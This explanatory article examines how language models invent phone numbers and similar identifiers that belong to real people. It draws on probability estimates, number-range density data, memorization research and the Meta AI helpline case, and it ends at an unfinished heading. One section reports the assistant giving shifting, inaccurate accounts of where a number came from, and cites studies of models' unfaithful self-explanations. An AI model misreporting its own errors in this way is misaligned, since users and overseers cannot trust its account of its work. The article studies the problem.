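# Invented phone numbers, account numbers and addresses that belong to real people

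## How an invented number can belong to someone

Language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and other data generators often write phone numbers, account numbers and street addresses without looking them up, and some of these belong to real people. A model may invent a number when a user asks for a fact it doesn't have, such as a small shop's phone number. It may also do so when the user asks for something made up, such as a sample invoice, a fictional character's address or a thousand customer records for testing new software. Artificial records made to resemble real ones are called synthetic data.

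An identifier is a number or piece of text that points to one person, account, line or place. An identifier is live if somebody holds it now. A collision happens when an invented identifier turns out to be live. The holder may have no connection to the model or its user, and may find out only when a stranger calls.

### Why a model writes a number it does not know

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short groups of digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones. The model learns these probabilities from a large amount of text, much of it from the web. In that text, "call us on" almost always comes before digits, and the digits nearly always have the right length and a familiar area code. The model therefore has millions of examples of what phone numbers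 look like, but a particular plumber's number may have appeared once or never. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says the most basic reason for false output is that training favours a plausible continuation over a true one, and that when the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation still reads as fluent and confident.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

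"Why Language Models Hallucinate" classes birthdays as arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from patterns in the rest of the data. It proves that a base model, which has had only its first round of training on raw text, has a minimum error rate on such facts. That minimum is roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, less some corrections that are usually small. If a fifth of birthday facts occur once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

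Phone numbers seem to fit this description even better. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers, while one about a seven-digit number behind a known area code has nearly ten million, and many private numbers appear on no web page at all. *PhantomBench* (2026), summing up earlier experiments, reports that in general, the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to fabricate something about it. But a wrong phone number, unlike a wrong birthday, can identify someone else, because the wrong answers to a question about one person's number include everyone else's number.

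Later training could teach a model to decline, and to some extent it does, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring methods reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, even a guess at a phone number with a one-in-ten-million chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so a blind guess has a lower expected score than "I don't know".

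Developers can also fine-tune a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the information, or let it consult outside sources. These measures help when a user wants the plumber's real number, but they do little when a user asks for an invented one, because the model then has no fact to look up and no reason to decline.

### What a valid format leaves open

An identifier is format-valid if it follows the published rules for length, allowed digits and check digits (digits computed from the others to catch typing errors), whether or not anyone holds it. Software can test this instantly, but people can easily read too much into the result. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* for its phone-number library defines a valid range as one from which carriers can freely assign numbers to users, and warns developers not to rely on the library to determine whether a number currently belongs to a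 specific user.

A pass from such a checker therefore means that a carrier could give the number to a customer, but it doesn't show whether one already has. For anyone who wanted a harmless fake, the pass is, if anything, a drawback, because a number that breaks the rules can't belong to anyone.

The chance that an invented identifier belongs to someone depends on the density of its range, which is the share of format-valid identifiers that are live. If a range holds 10,000 format-valid phone numbers and carriers have given out 6,000 of them, its density is 0.6. A number picked from that range, with each equally likely, will reach somebody six times in ten, and even a perfect random-number generator would not lower that rate. Reserved ranges have a density of zero because the issuing body promises never to assign their identifiers to anyone.

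### Chance, prefix completion and memorization

When a range of numbers is full, an invented number in that range can match a real one by chance, even if the holder appears nowhere in the training data. Two other mechanisms can cause more of these matches.

Prefix completion means starting with real leading digits, or a real street, and inventing the rest. Area codes and the digits just after them recur across thousands of web pages, and the user's request sometimes includes them. Published numbers come from ranges in use, so a number invented from a real prefix tends to fall in one of those ranges too.

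Memorization means that a model reproduces an identifier because the identifier was in its training data. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) test for this strictly in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. They give the model the text that preceded an email address, phone number or IP address in the original document, have it choose the most probable token at every step, and count the identifier as memorized only if the model reproduces all of it exactly. One older open model reproduced 13.6% of the 483 identifiers they tried.

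In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in 32 languages and found that prefix completion can be mistaken for memorization. They measured how much of each phone number was already visible in the prompt. For their largest model, the overlap averaged 0.85 when the model produced the right number and 0.18 when it did not. When they read through the successes, they found that many were fax numbers or extensions that differed by a digit or two from a number already in the prompt, so the model had to supply very little. A near miss of this kind can also be a working number. If a firm holds a block of consecutive numbers, a call with the wrong last digit still reaches one of its desks.

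### Why the same numbers come up again and again

Models show concentration, the tendency to produce a few identifiers far more often than an even draw would. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families each had a favourite too. The preference for 42 probably arises because the number is common in training text, according to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026).

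Much of the unevenness comes from instruction tuning, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions, and in every pair the tuned version's output was further from the requested distribution. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that tuned models produce the digit 7 too often and avoid repeats within a sequence, much as people do when trying to look random.

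A model can repeat itself even when it generates a long string, which has far more possible values than a choice among a hundred integers. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular reports that 50 separate requests to Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords, and one 16-character string appeared 18 times. These figures can't be applied directly to phone numbers, but they show that a string's length and irregular look are not evidence that every possibility was equally likely.

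A model that can run code can easily avoid this by calling a proper random-number generator. Irregular found that coding agents asked for a password sometimes did so and sometimes wrote one directly, and that changing "generate" to "suggest" in the request could be enough to change which method they used. For phone numbers, a generator would stop the model from favoring certain numbers, but it wouldn't change the share of possible numbers that belong to real people.

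### The chance of a collision

These quantities fit into one formula for the probability P that an output is live:

P = r·a + (1 − r)·Σ q(k)·d(k)

Here r is the share of outputs that the model recalls from its training data, and a is the share of those that are still live. The remaining outputs, 1 − r, are inventions. Of these, a share q(k) falls in range k, and d(k) is the density of that range. The sum runs over all ranges. Prefix completion changes q(k) by moving inventions into ranges where people have numbers, so it has no separate term.

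Take some assumed figures. Let r = 0.05 and a = 0.6, and let 70% of inventions fall in a range of density 0.6 and 30% in a range of density 0.1. Recall contributes 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Invention contributes 0.95 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.43. The total is about 46%, and chance accounts for some 93% of it. Setting r to zero would barely lower the total, to 45%. Changing where the inventions fall does far more:

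| Where the inventions fall (r = 0.05, a = 0.6, all figures assumed) | P | Part of P due to recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70% at density 0.6, 30% at density 0.1 | 46% | 7% |
| All at density 0.6 | 60% | 5% |
| All at density 0.1 | 12.5% | 24% |
| All in a reserved range | 3% | 100% |

The formula depends on the assumption that, within a range, the model's choice of number is independent of which numbers are in service. This can fail because a model might favour numbers close to published ones, which are more likely than average to be in service, or tidy patterns that carriers assign on different terms. The usual fix is to divide the ranges more finely, so that a firm's block of extensions, for example, counts as a range with its own density. If each range were a single number, the formula would be exact but useless, because it would require the status of every number and the model's probability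 of writing it.

The assumption still holds when a model favours certain numbers, provided those numbers are no more likely to be live than their neighbours. But P becomes a poor guide to any one model. If a model always writes the same number, from a range of density 0.6, its collision rate is either zero or 100%, even though the average over many such models is 60%. Tests have a milder form of the same problem. If 50 invented phone numbers repeated as unevenly as Irregular's 50 passwords, the measured collision rate would have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, compared with 7 for 50 different numbers, because the 50 outputs would provide only as much information as about seven independent draws.

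### Reaching anyone, reaching one person, matching a name

In the formula, a collision means that the number reaches anyone at all. Reaching one particular person is a different event, and a number printed beside a name being that person's own is a third.

In the range of 10,000 numbers with 6,000 holders, a number drawn uniformly at random has a 60% chance of belonging to somebody, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of belonging to any given holder. If the model writes the number next to the name of one of the holders, the chance that it is that person's number is therefore also 1 in 10,000, and lower if the model has to guess the range as well. To do much better, a model needs the link between name and number from its training data or from the prompt.

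In experiments, too, such links rarely surface. Luo and colleagues gave models a person's name, sometimes with an email address, and asked for the phone number. Fewer than 0.01% of attempts succeeded, and in every successful case the email address they had supplied contained the phone number's digits. In an earlier survey, *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) also concluded that the private data models produce is often not tied to specific individuals.

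These findings don't show how often invented numbers belong to real people, because memorization research tests only whether an output matches the training data. A working phone number that wasn't in that data counts as a non-match, even though a call to it would reach the person who holds it.

*AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, describes research by Yael Eiger and collaborators on how people can use chatbots to find personal information on individuals. This research concerns the match between name and number. A chatbot with web access may find the match by looking the number up rather than inventing or recalling it, and the formula does not cover such cases.

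A model may also give out a stranger's number by accurately recalling it from an old web page, because carriers reissue numbers that customers give up. The formula correctly counts such a number as live, although the name beside it is now wrong.

Whether a collision does any harm depends on how the number is used. A live number in an unpublished short story bothers nobody, but on a page headed "customer service" it invites calls. A number in a test database is harmless until the software under test sends a text message to every record. Suppose, again with assumed figures, that a chatbot gives out 1,000 invented helpline numbers, that 46% are live, and that one user in fifty dials. About nine calls would reach strangers. If the numbers were all different, nine people would each get one wrong call, and most wouldn't mind. If the chatbot gave out the same live number every time, its holder would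 get about twenty calls.

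## How full the phone number ranges are

Few countries publish how full their phone number ranges are, so the best available estimates come from counts made for other purposes. Regulators record how many numbers carriers have assigned to customers. Survey researchers dial numbers at random and note which ones work. In 2025, researchers at the University of Vienna published a count of how many possible mobile numbers have a WhatsApp account.

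For the United States alone, these sources give figures from 5% to 80%. Some of the gap exists because they count different things, since many assigned numbers have no phone attached and many phones have no WhatsApp account. The rest exists because they divide by different totals. Dividing by every number that fits the format gives a much lower share than dividing by only the numbers in blocks that carriers are using.

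### Numbers that carriers have assigned

A US phone number has a three-digit area code and seven more digits, and the first three of those seven identify a block of 10,000 numbers. Carriers used to receive whole blocks of that size, but most now receive blocks of 1,000. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, requires them to report twice a year how many of their numbers they have assigned, meaning that a customer is using them. According to the FCC's *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026), carriers held 1.79 billion numbers at the end of 2024 and had assigned 1.04 billion of them, or 58.1%. (The report's list of highlights gives 53.1%, but its tables agree on 58.1%, and 53.1% was the figure for December 2022.)

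Mobile carriers had assigned 79.7% of their numbers, long-established local phone companies 38.0% and internet-phone providers 30.7%. Paging companies had assigned 5.2% of the 37 million numbers they still held. The share of numbers assigned was 77% in the District of Columbia and 29% in Alaska. Among area codes, it ranged from 83% in California's 657 to 0.4% in South Carolina's 821, which opened in August 2024. In 657, mobile carriers had assigned 4.1 million numbers, were temporarily holding back 189,000 after customers had left, and had 177,000 available. A number invented inside those carriers' blocks would therefore have about a 92% chance of belonging to somebody.

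Regulators moved to smaller blocks to save numbers, which also made invented numbers more likely to belong to someone. Carriers had assigned 62% of the numbers in the blocks of 1,000 that they received under this policy. Based on the FCC table, the share would have been about 30% if the same carriers had been required to take blocks of 10,000. The overall share of numbers assigned has risen from 47.9% in June 2010 to 58.1%. Nearly half of that rise came in the second half of 2024, when the share for newer local phone companies jumped from 50.5% to 58.6%. A change in how some of these companies report may explain part of the rise.

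The count of assigned numbers is higher than the number of phones that would ring. The FCC's *Voice Telephone Services* counted 473 million retail phone connections in June 2025, fewer than half the 1.04 billion assigned numbers. A company with its own switchboard may have many more numbers than lines, and services that turn faxes into email use thousands of numbers. A stranger who dials a spare number in a company's block might reach a receptionist or a recorded message. The true density of landline ranges therefore lies between the densities these two counts imply, but it is hard to say where.

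For mobile phones the gap is smaller, because carriers typically give each subscriber one number. There were 395 million mobile subscriptions and 524 million assigned mobile numbers. Customers who moved a landline number to a mobile carrier, or the reverse, account for only a few million, too few to explain the difference. Mobile carriers hold 657 million numbers in total. Subscriptions equal 60% of that total and assigned numbers equal 80%, so US mobile blocks are probably between 60% and 80% full.

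These percentages cover only blocks that carriers already hold, so they overstate the chance that a number drawn from the whole format is in use. They also rely on the carriers' own reports. NARUC, the association of US state utility regulators, passed a resolution in February 2024 noting that many carriers fail to meet basic reporting requirements and that no carrier had been audited in at least a decade.

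Britain publishes less data. Ofcom, the UK telecoms regulator, lists every block of numbers as "Free" or "Allocated" and updates the list weekly, but it does not generally collect information on the use of individual numbers. Mobile providers receive blocks of 100,000, and Ofcom has no record of how many of those numbers they issue to customers, so an allocated block could be almost full or almost empty.

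The original British mobile range had 300 million usable numbers and was almost exhausted by late 2006, according to the hobbyist website *UK Area Codes and Phone Number Information*. Ofcom opened the ranges from 071 to 075 to mobile services in *Telephone Numbering* (2006). Each of these five ranges has room for 100 million numbers, which brings the total to about 800 million for a population of under 70 million. Even if every resident had two mobile numbers, most of the range would be unused.

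### Numbers that work when someone dials them

Unlike someone who wants a harmless fake number, pollsters who call people at random want their invented numbers to reach households, including those that no directory lists. They have spent decades learning where to find such numbers.

Telephone surveys were difficult in the 1970s and 1980s because most numbers did not reach a home. Hogue and Chapman (1984), in *An Investigation of PSU Cutoff Points for a Random Digit Dialing Survey*, describe how the US Census Bureau dealt with this using a two-stage method now known as the Mitofsky–Waksberg design. The survey team picks a working combination of area code and next three digits at random, then adds two random digits. These eight digits define a block of 100 consecutive numbers. The team adds two more random digits and dials. If the call reaches a business or a dead line, the team discards the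 block and starts again. If it reaches a home, the team dials other numbers in the block until it has found a fixed number of households, which was twelve in the Census Bureau's trial.

About 20% of numbers across all blocks were residential, compared with about 63% in the blocks where that single call succeeded. *Effectiveness of the Waksberg Telephone Sampling Method*, a study of the method in and around Washington, DC, in 1991, found a proportionally larger increase, from 11% at the first stage to 54% at the second.

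The jump happens because phone companies fill some blocks and leave others empty. Let *p* be the share of residential numbers in a block. A block passes the first call with probability *p*, so fuller blocks pass more often, and the average share in the blocks that pass is

mean of *p*² ÷ mean of *p*

If every block were 20% residential, reaching a home on the first call to a block would leave the chance of reaching another there at 0.20. For that chance to be 0.63, the mean of *p*², where *p* is the residential share of a block, has to be 0.126, which gives *p* a standard deviation of about 0.29. For example, both figures would fit if about a third of blocks were 63% residential and the rest had no homes.

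Prefix completion works much like the first call. If a model copies the first eight digits of a real household's number and makes up the last two, the result is in a block that contains at least one home, and blocks with more homes are more likely to be copied from. By the Census Bureau's figures, knowing six real digits gave a 20% chance of reaching a home and knowing eight gave 63%. Those landline figures are from 1984 and the levels will have changed, but the effect will persist wherever carriers fill their blocks unevenly.

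A directory listing, like a number on a web page, is a good sign that the numbers around it are in use. *Zero Banks* (Boyle, Bucuvalas and colleagues, 2009) cites a 1995 study in which only 3.7% of working household numbers were in blocks of 100 that had no number listed in a directory. In a large 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, such blocks supplied only about 1% of the landline interviews.

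Knowing that a block contains one home leaves a lot of uncertainty about how many others it contains. Hogue and Chapman fitted a distribution to the blocks that pass the first call. In it, about 28% of the blocks are at most half residential, and about 2% have twelve homes or fewer. They took the distribution's shape from 104 blocks that averaged 74% residential, but scaled it to an average of 63%.

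All these surveys counted only homes, so they understate the chance that an invented number will reach somebody. The Census Bureau, for example, treated a call to a dentist's office as a failure, even though an invented number that reached the office would belong to a real business.

Pew Research Center's *Advances in Telephone Survey Sampling* (2015) reports that 38% of randomly dialed US cellphone numbers were not working, so 62% were. In June 2015, mobile carriers had assigned 70.8% of their numbers, according to the FCC. This gap of about nine points supports the view that some assigned numbers are not connected to a phone.

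A second estimate can be worked out from the same Pew report. Companies that sell phone samples offer a flag that marks each number as active or inactive, and Pew tested one such flag by dialing. Of the cellphone numbers with an inactive flag, 15% turned out to be working residential phones. Of those with an active flag, one in ten was non-working or non-residential. Pew also estimated that 8% of all working residential cellphones had the inactive flag. If *W* is the share of all dialed numbers that were working and residential, these figures require

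0.92*W* ÷ 0.90 + 0.08*W* ÷ 0.15 = 1

and *W* comes out at about 0.64. That is close to the 62% from direct dialing, although the two measures are not quite the same, because *W* leaves out working business phones. The test also has a practical lesson for anyone who hopes to screen invented numbers with such a service. In Pew's sample, a number with a clean "inactive" result still had about a one in seven chance of being somebody's phone.

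Dialing probably comes closest to measuring what matters here, since if a number rings, a stranger can call it by mistake. The main weakness of the dialing result is its age. The share of numbers that mobile carriers have assigned has risen by about nine percentage points since 2015, so the working share may well be higher than 62% now. But the subscription count for 2025 gave 60%, so I would not be confident that the working share has risen.

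### Numbers with a WhatsApp account

*Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues, 2025) checked 63 billion possible mobile numbers in 245 countries against WhatsApp's register of users. Between December 2024 and April 2025 it found about 3.5 billion accounts, or one for every 18 numbers. The list consisted mostly of mobile numbers that Google's phone-number library accepts as valid, so for most countries the result is the share of all validly formatted mobile numbers that have a WhatsApp account. The US list also includes landlines, because US mobile and landline numbers have the same format.

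| Country | Candidate numbers | WhatsApp accounts | Share with an account | Accounts per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.33 billion | 749 million | 22.5% | 52 |
| Russia | 1.00 billion | 133 million | 13.3% | 91 |
| Germany | 1.33 billion | 75 million | 5.6% | 88 |
| Indonesia | 4.44 billion | 235 million | 5.3% | 84 |
| United States | 2.87 billion | 138 million | 4.8% | 40 |
| Brazil | 14.74 billion | 207 million | 1.4% | 98 |
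| China | 5.21 billion | 2.3 million | 0.04% | 0.2 |

WhatsApp's popularity explains little of this. Brazil has nearly twice as many accounts per resident as India, but its density is a sixteenth of India's. The number of possible mobile numbers per resident matters more. India has about two, whereas Brazil's list has about seventy, partly because it includes every number in both an old and a new format.

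Austria is the extreme case, because its mobile numbers can have 7 to 13 digits, which allows 511 billion numbers for about 9 million people. Gegenhuber and colleagues cut the list to 480 million by keeping only ranges in which they knew of issued numbers. In Indonesia, keeping only the prefixes that mobile operators use cut the list from 88.9 billion to 4.4 billion. If few accounts lay outside the narrower lists, the share of numbers with an account rose about a thousandfold in Austria and twentyfold in Indonesia.

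Countries that allow long phone numbers look safer than they are. Each extra digit multiplies the possible numbers by ten, so the longest numbers make up nearly all of Austria's 511 billion possible numbers, even though the ones in use are mostly shorter. A number picked uniformly at random from the full list would almost never reach anyone, but a language model tends to write numbers of the usual length with familiar prefixes, and those ranges are much fuller.

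Everywhere, the WhatsApp count underestimates how many numbers are live, and in some places it does so by a lot. It misses phones without WhatsApp and nearly all landlines. The United States has almost three mobile subscriptions for every WhatsApp account. China had banned the app, and most people in South Korea use a local rival, KakaoTalk. WhatsApp has only about four accounts per 100 South Korean residents, but when Kim and colleagues checked 101,000 numbers for a 2015 paper, half had KakaoTalk accounts.

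Counting WhatsApp accounts could also overstate how many numbers are in use, but this error seems small. WhatsApp deletes inactive accounts only after about 120 days, so an account can remain after its owner stops using the number. However, more than 90% of the accounts had been active within the previous month.

Ofcom has no count of numbers in use in Britain, but WhatsApp's 66.8 million UK accounts give a minimum of about 8% of the 800 million possible mobile numbers. The share in use must be higher within the blocks that providers have opened, but the public figures don't show by how much.

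The Vienna team also checked a list of numbers that had certainly been in use. The list contained the phone numbers of about 500 million Facebook users, collected in 2019 and leaked in 2021. Of the 488 million valid numbers, 58% had a WhatsApp account in 2025. Among the 32 million US numbers on the list, 19.2 million (60%) had an account, more than twelve times the rate for US numbers in general. Facebook users are probably more likely than most people to use WhatsApp, which would exaggerate the contrast, but both figures leave out phones without WhatsApp. A number that a model reproduces from an old document has a good chance of reaching somebody even after six years.

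### Low and high estimates

Dividing each US count by the same total, the 2.87 billion numbers with a valid format, makes the sources comparable. Carriers hold about 62% of these numbers and have assigned 58% of what they hold, so about 36% of the total are assigned. Lines in service equal 16% of the total, and WhatsApp accounts 5%. For a number with a real US area code and seven random digits, a density between 16% and 36% seems reasonable. If the model has also copied enough digits to land in a mobile carrier's block, the density rises to between 60% and 80%, and it is higher in the most crowded area codes.

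No comparable range is possible for the other countries, because the only count is of WhatsApp accounts. Their figures are best read as minimums, except for Austria's, which are upper limits on the share of numbers with an account. Austria is not among the fifty countries with the most accounts, so it must have fewer than Uganda, which ranks fiftieth with 10.7 million.

| Country and what is counted | Any format-valid number | Ranges in use | Increase |
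|---|---|---|---|
| United States, assigned numbers | 36% | 58% in all carriers' blocks, 80% in mobile blocks | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| United States, lines in service | 16% | 60% in mobile blocks | 3.6 times |
| United Kingdom, WhatsApp accounts | 8% | Not known | Not known |
| Indonesia, WhatsApp accounts | 0.3% | 5.3% | 20 times |
| Austria, WhatsApp accounts | Below 0.003% | Below 2.3% | About 1,000 times |

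## A chatbot's rail helpline number that belonged to a stranger

In June 2025 Barry Smethurst, a record shop worker, was trying to get a train from Saddleworth to Manchester, in the north of England. He asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp for the helpline number of the train company, TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him the mobile number of James Gray, a WhatsApp user nearly 170 miles away in Oxfordshire. The Guardian reported the case that month. *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI failures, classes it as an incident in which harm actually occurred.

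Smethurst thought the number looked private and challenged the assistant. Fabbri reports in *Meta's Chatbot Shares Private Phone Number by Mistake* that the assistant first described the number as fictional, then as taken from a database by mistake, and finally as generated. Meta told the Guardian that the number was on a public website and had the same first five digits as the TransPennine Express customer service number. The company also said it did not train the assistant on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp.

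TransPennine Express' *Cheap ticket alerts* page lists the train company's two main numbers, 0345 600 1671 for calls and 07812 223336 for WhatsApp messages. British mobile numbers begin with 07, so the number that shares five digits with Gray's mobile must be the WhatsApp line, and Gray's number must also begin 07812. RailAdvent's *TransPennine Express introduces WhatsApp for its rail passengers* (2019) shows that the WhatsApp line had been public since February 2019. A model trained on web text therefore had plenty of opportunity to learn that the company's number starts with 07812, even if it never learned the rest.

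### What five correct digits leave open

A British mobile number has eleven digits, so a million numbers begin with 07812. If the assistant kept that prefix and was equally likely to write any of the million, it had a one in a million chance of writing Gray's number. Its chance of writing a number that belonged to someone was the share of the million in use. Nobody has published that share, but at 8%, the minimum for British mobile numbers as a whole, 80,000 people would have a number beginning 07812. At 60%, a plausible figure for US mobile blocks, 600,000 would.

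A one-in-a-million match can still be a coincidence, because nobody had named Gray in advance. If the last digits had been different, there is a fair chance that the same story would have appeared with another person's name in it.

It might seem that a model that knows more of the right number would be less likely to reach a stranger. In fact this barely helps until the model knows all of it. Suppose that *m* numbers share the correct prefix, one of them is the right number, and a share *d* of the others are live. An even draw gives the right number with probability 1/*m* and a stranger's with probability *d*(1 − 1/*m*). With *d* assumed to be 0.6:

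| Correct leading digits | Numbers left | Chance of any one number, right or wrong | Chance of reaching a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 60% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 54% |
| 11 | 1 | Certain | 0% |

When the chatbot gets more digits right, its wrong answers fall on fewer strangers, but each stranger's number is given out more often. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the helpline. With five correct digits, the answers would be spread over a million numbers, and few would be given out more than once. With ten correct digits, each of the nine wrong numbers would go to about 1,000 people. Users are also less likely to notice that a nearly correct number is wrong, since anyone who half remembers the real one will recognize the start of it.

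A longer prefix may also raise *d*. The prefix 07812 covers ten of Ofcom's blocks. If a model also gets the sixth digit right, its number falls in the same block as the train company's line, and a provider has certainly opened that block. Pollsters relied on the same effect when they dialled US landlines.

Scammers deliberately use some phone numbers that are close to real ones. A participant in *International Students and Scams* (2025) reached a wrong number where people posing as customer service agents for the retailer Target tried to get personal information. The study compares this to registering a misspelled web address and waiting for visitors who mistype. An almost correct helpline number could therefore reach a fraudster more often than chance would suggest.

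### Did the model recall Gray's number?

Meta pointed out that Gray's number shares a prefix with the train company's, which suggests that the model began with the company's number and made up the remaining digits. But Meta also pointed out that Gray's number was on a public website, which suggests instead that the model reproduced it from its training data.

A rough calculation can compare the two explanations, recall and prefix completion. The 800 million possible British mobile numbers fall under 800 five-digit prefixes, 300 of them in the original mobile range. If the model had recalled an unrelated mobile number, the chance that it would begin 07812 is between 1 in 300 and 1 in 800. If the model had completed a prefix, the number would almost certainly begin that way. But a recalled number must have been on the web, while a completed number would be there only as often as live mobile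 numbers in general are.

If 1% of live mobile numbers are on a public page, the website favours recall by 100 to 1 and the prefix favours completion by at least 300 to 1. Together they favour completion by between 3 and 8 to 1. If the share is 0.1%, they favour recall by between 1.25 and 3.3 to 1. The two facts nearly cancel, so the answer depends on how often models recall numbers and how often they complete them. Experiments suggest that models rarely recall a phone number exactly without the text that surrounded it, which makes completion the likelier explanation. The website is also weaker evidence of recall than it looks, because reporters can more easily trace and name the holder of a published number.

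A mixture of the two is possible. The model could have started with 07812 because of the train company, then continued with the rest of Gray's number because it followed those five digits in the training data. This would explain both of the facts Meta gave. But the train company's number was probably among the most widely published with that prefix, so a model completing the prefix from memory should have been more likely to produce the helpline number.

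The assistant may have run a web search and taken the number from the wrong page, rather than inventing or remembering it. Meta could check its server logs to see whether a search took place and which pages came back.

If there was no search, three further tests would help to separate recall from completion:

- Meta could look for Gray's number in the training data. If it isn't there, the model can't have memorized it. If it is, the question stays open.
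- The company could rerun the June 2025 version of the model and read off the probability of each digit after 07812. An even draw gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, or one in a million for all six. A well-memorized number might get 0.9 per digit, or 53% for all six.
- It could put the same question to that version many times. In 100 even draws from a million numbers, the chance of seeing any number twice is about 0.5%, so repeats would rule out an even draw.

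Producing Gray's number repeatedly wouldn't by itself prove recall, because models produce some numbers more often than others. If the last six digits also kept turning up after other companies' prefixes, they would be a pattern the model produces often. Recall would be the better explanation if those digits appeared only after 07812, and more often when the request contained words from the web page that listed Gray's number.

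An earlier case involving the same company's chatbot looks much less like a random draw in which every number is equally likely. Futurism describes how Meta AI kept giving strangers the phone number of Rob Price, a Business Insider journalist, who then ended up in a WhatsApp group where people asked him questions in Spanish. The cause remained unclear, but the same number would be very unlikely to come up repeatedly in random draws from a million. In Smethurst's case only one output is public, which isn't enough to show whether the chatbot gave out the same number repeatedly.

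### Why the assistant's explanations settle little

The assistant's own explanations can't settle whether it invented the number, although two of the three suggest that it did. A model asked to explain an answer produces new text, and the conversation so far, including the user's suspicions, shapes that text.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested such explanations in a setting where the cause of the error was known. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence raised the rate at which three small open models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The explanations therefore nearly always omitted the real cause, though the experiment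 could not establish whether the planted sentence influenced them in some unstated way.

A convincing admission of error doesn't mean much either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the models what had led to their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, but it had the lowest accuracy of the six when it saw the answers without context, at 23% against 33% for guessing, and the highest average confidence, at 88%. The study used only three texts, so it isn't enough to show how common this is.

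Researchers disagree about how far models can observe their own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, and may give a coherent but misleading reason just to please the user. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more success. Researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity and tested whether the model's description of its own state reflected that concept. Models could give accurate reports, but not consistently. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, and another in which models' judgments about grammar showed no such advantage. It concludes that any ability to introspect is narrow and unreliable.

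The assistant first explained that the number was fictional, but only a check against the phone network could have supported that claim. Even if a model could reliably detect that it had made up a number, that would not show whether the number belonged to someone.

### Copying the number or declining

The most direct remedy is to stop the model from composing phone numbers when a user wants a real one. The software around the model would find the company's official website, fetch its contact page and extract the phone numbers. It would then compare any number in the draft answer with these and let it through only if every digit matched. Otherwise the assistant would say that it could not find a number and link to the contact page. Gray's number would have failed this test because only its first five digits matched the train company's WhatsApp line.

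Ordinary software should do the comparison, because it can match two strings of digits without guessing. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis of why models produce false statements also covers models that search and retrieve. Such a model still has an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing useful.

Some companies already use a stricter version. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, has a Digital Assistant that uses AI only to work out what the customer is asking. Staff have written the answers in advance, and if none fits, the software passes the customer to a human adviser. The assistant can't invent a phone number, but it can only answer questions that someone anticipated.

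A chatbot that gave only phone numbers found on official pages may have to refuse many questions it would otherwise answer. For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive put 178 questions about brands' phone numbers to seven AI search products. The products gave a number 91% of the time. When they cited a source, the number was on the cited page in 93% of cases, so invention seems to have been fairly uncommon. But only 64% of the numbers were on the brand's own customer service pages. If that share applied to every answer with a number, a rule that accepted only those pages would have allowed about 58 numbers per 100 questions and turned another 33 into refusals.

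Not all of the remaining 36% were wrong, despite the article's title. The hotel group IHG, for example, had several numbers listed, and Seer notes that all of them may reach it. The agency also sells advice on how brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Still, the gap between 93% and 64% suggests that most of the mismatches were numbers copied correctly from somewhere else.

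Users sometimes ask for a phone number that doesn't exist. Freiberger's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number* describes how Google's Gemini gave out a stranger's number as the WhatsApp support line of the payment service PayBox, which has no such line. Better search could not have found a correct number, so the only safe response was to decline to give one. An assistant that widens its search every time it finds nothing will eventually find a number that belongs to someone else.

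### When the page itself is wrong

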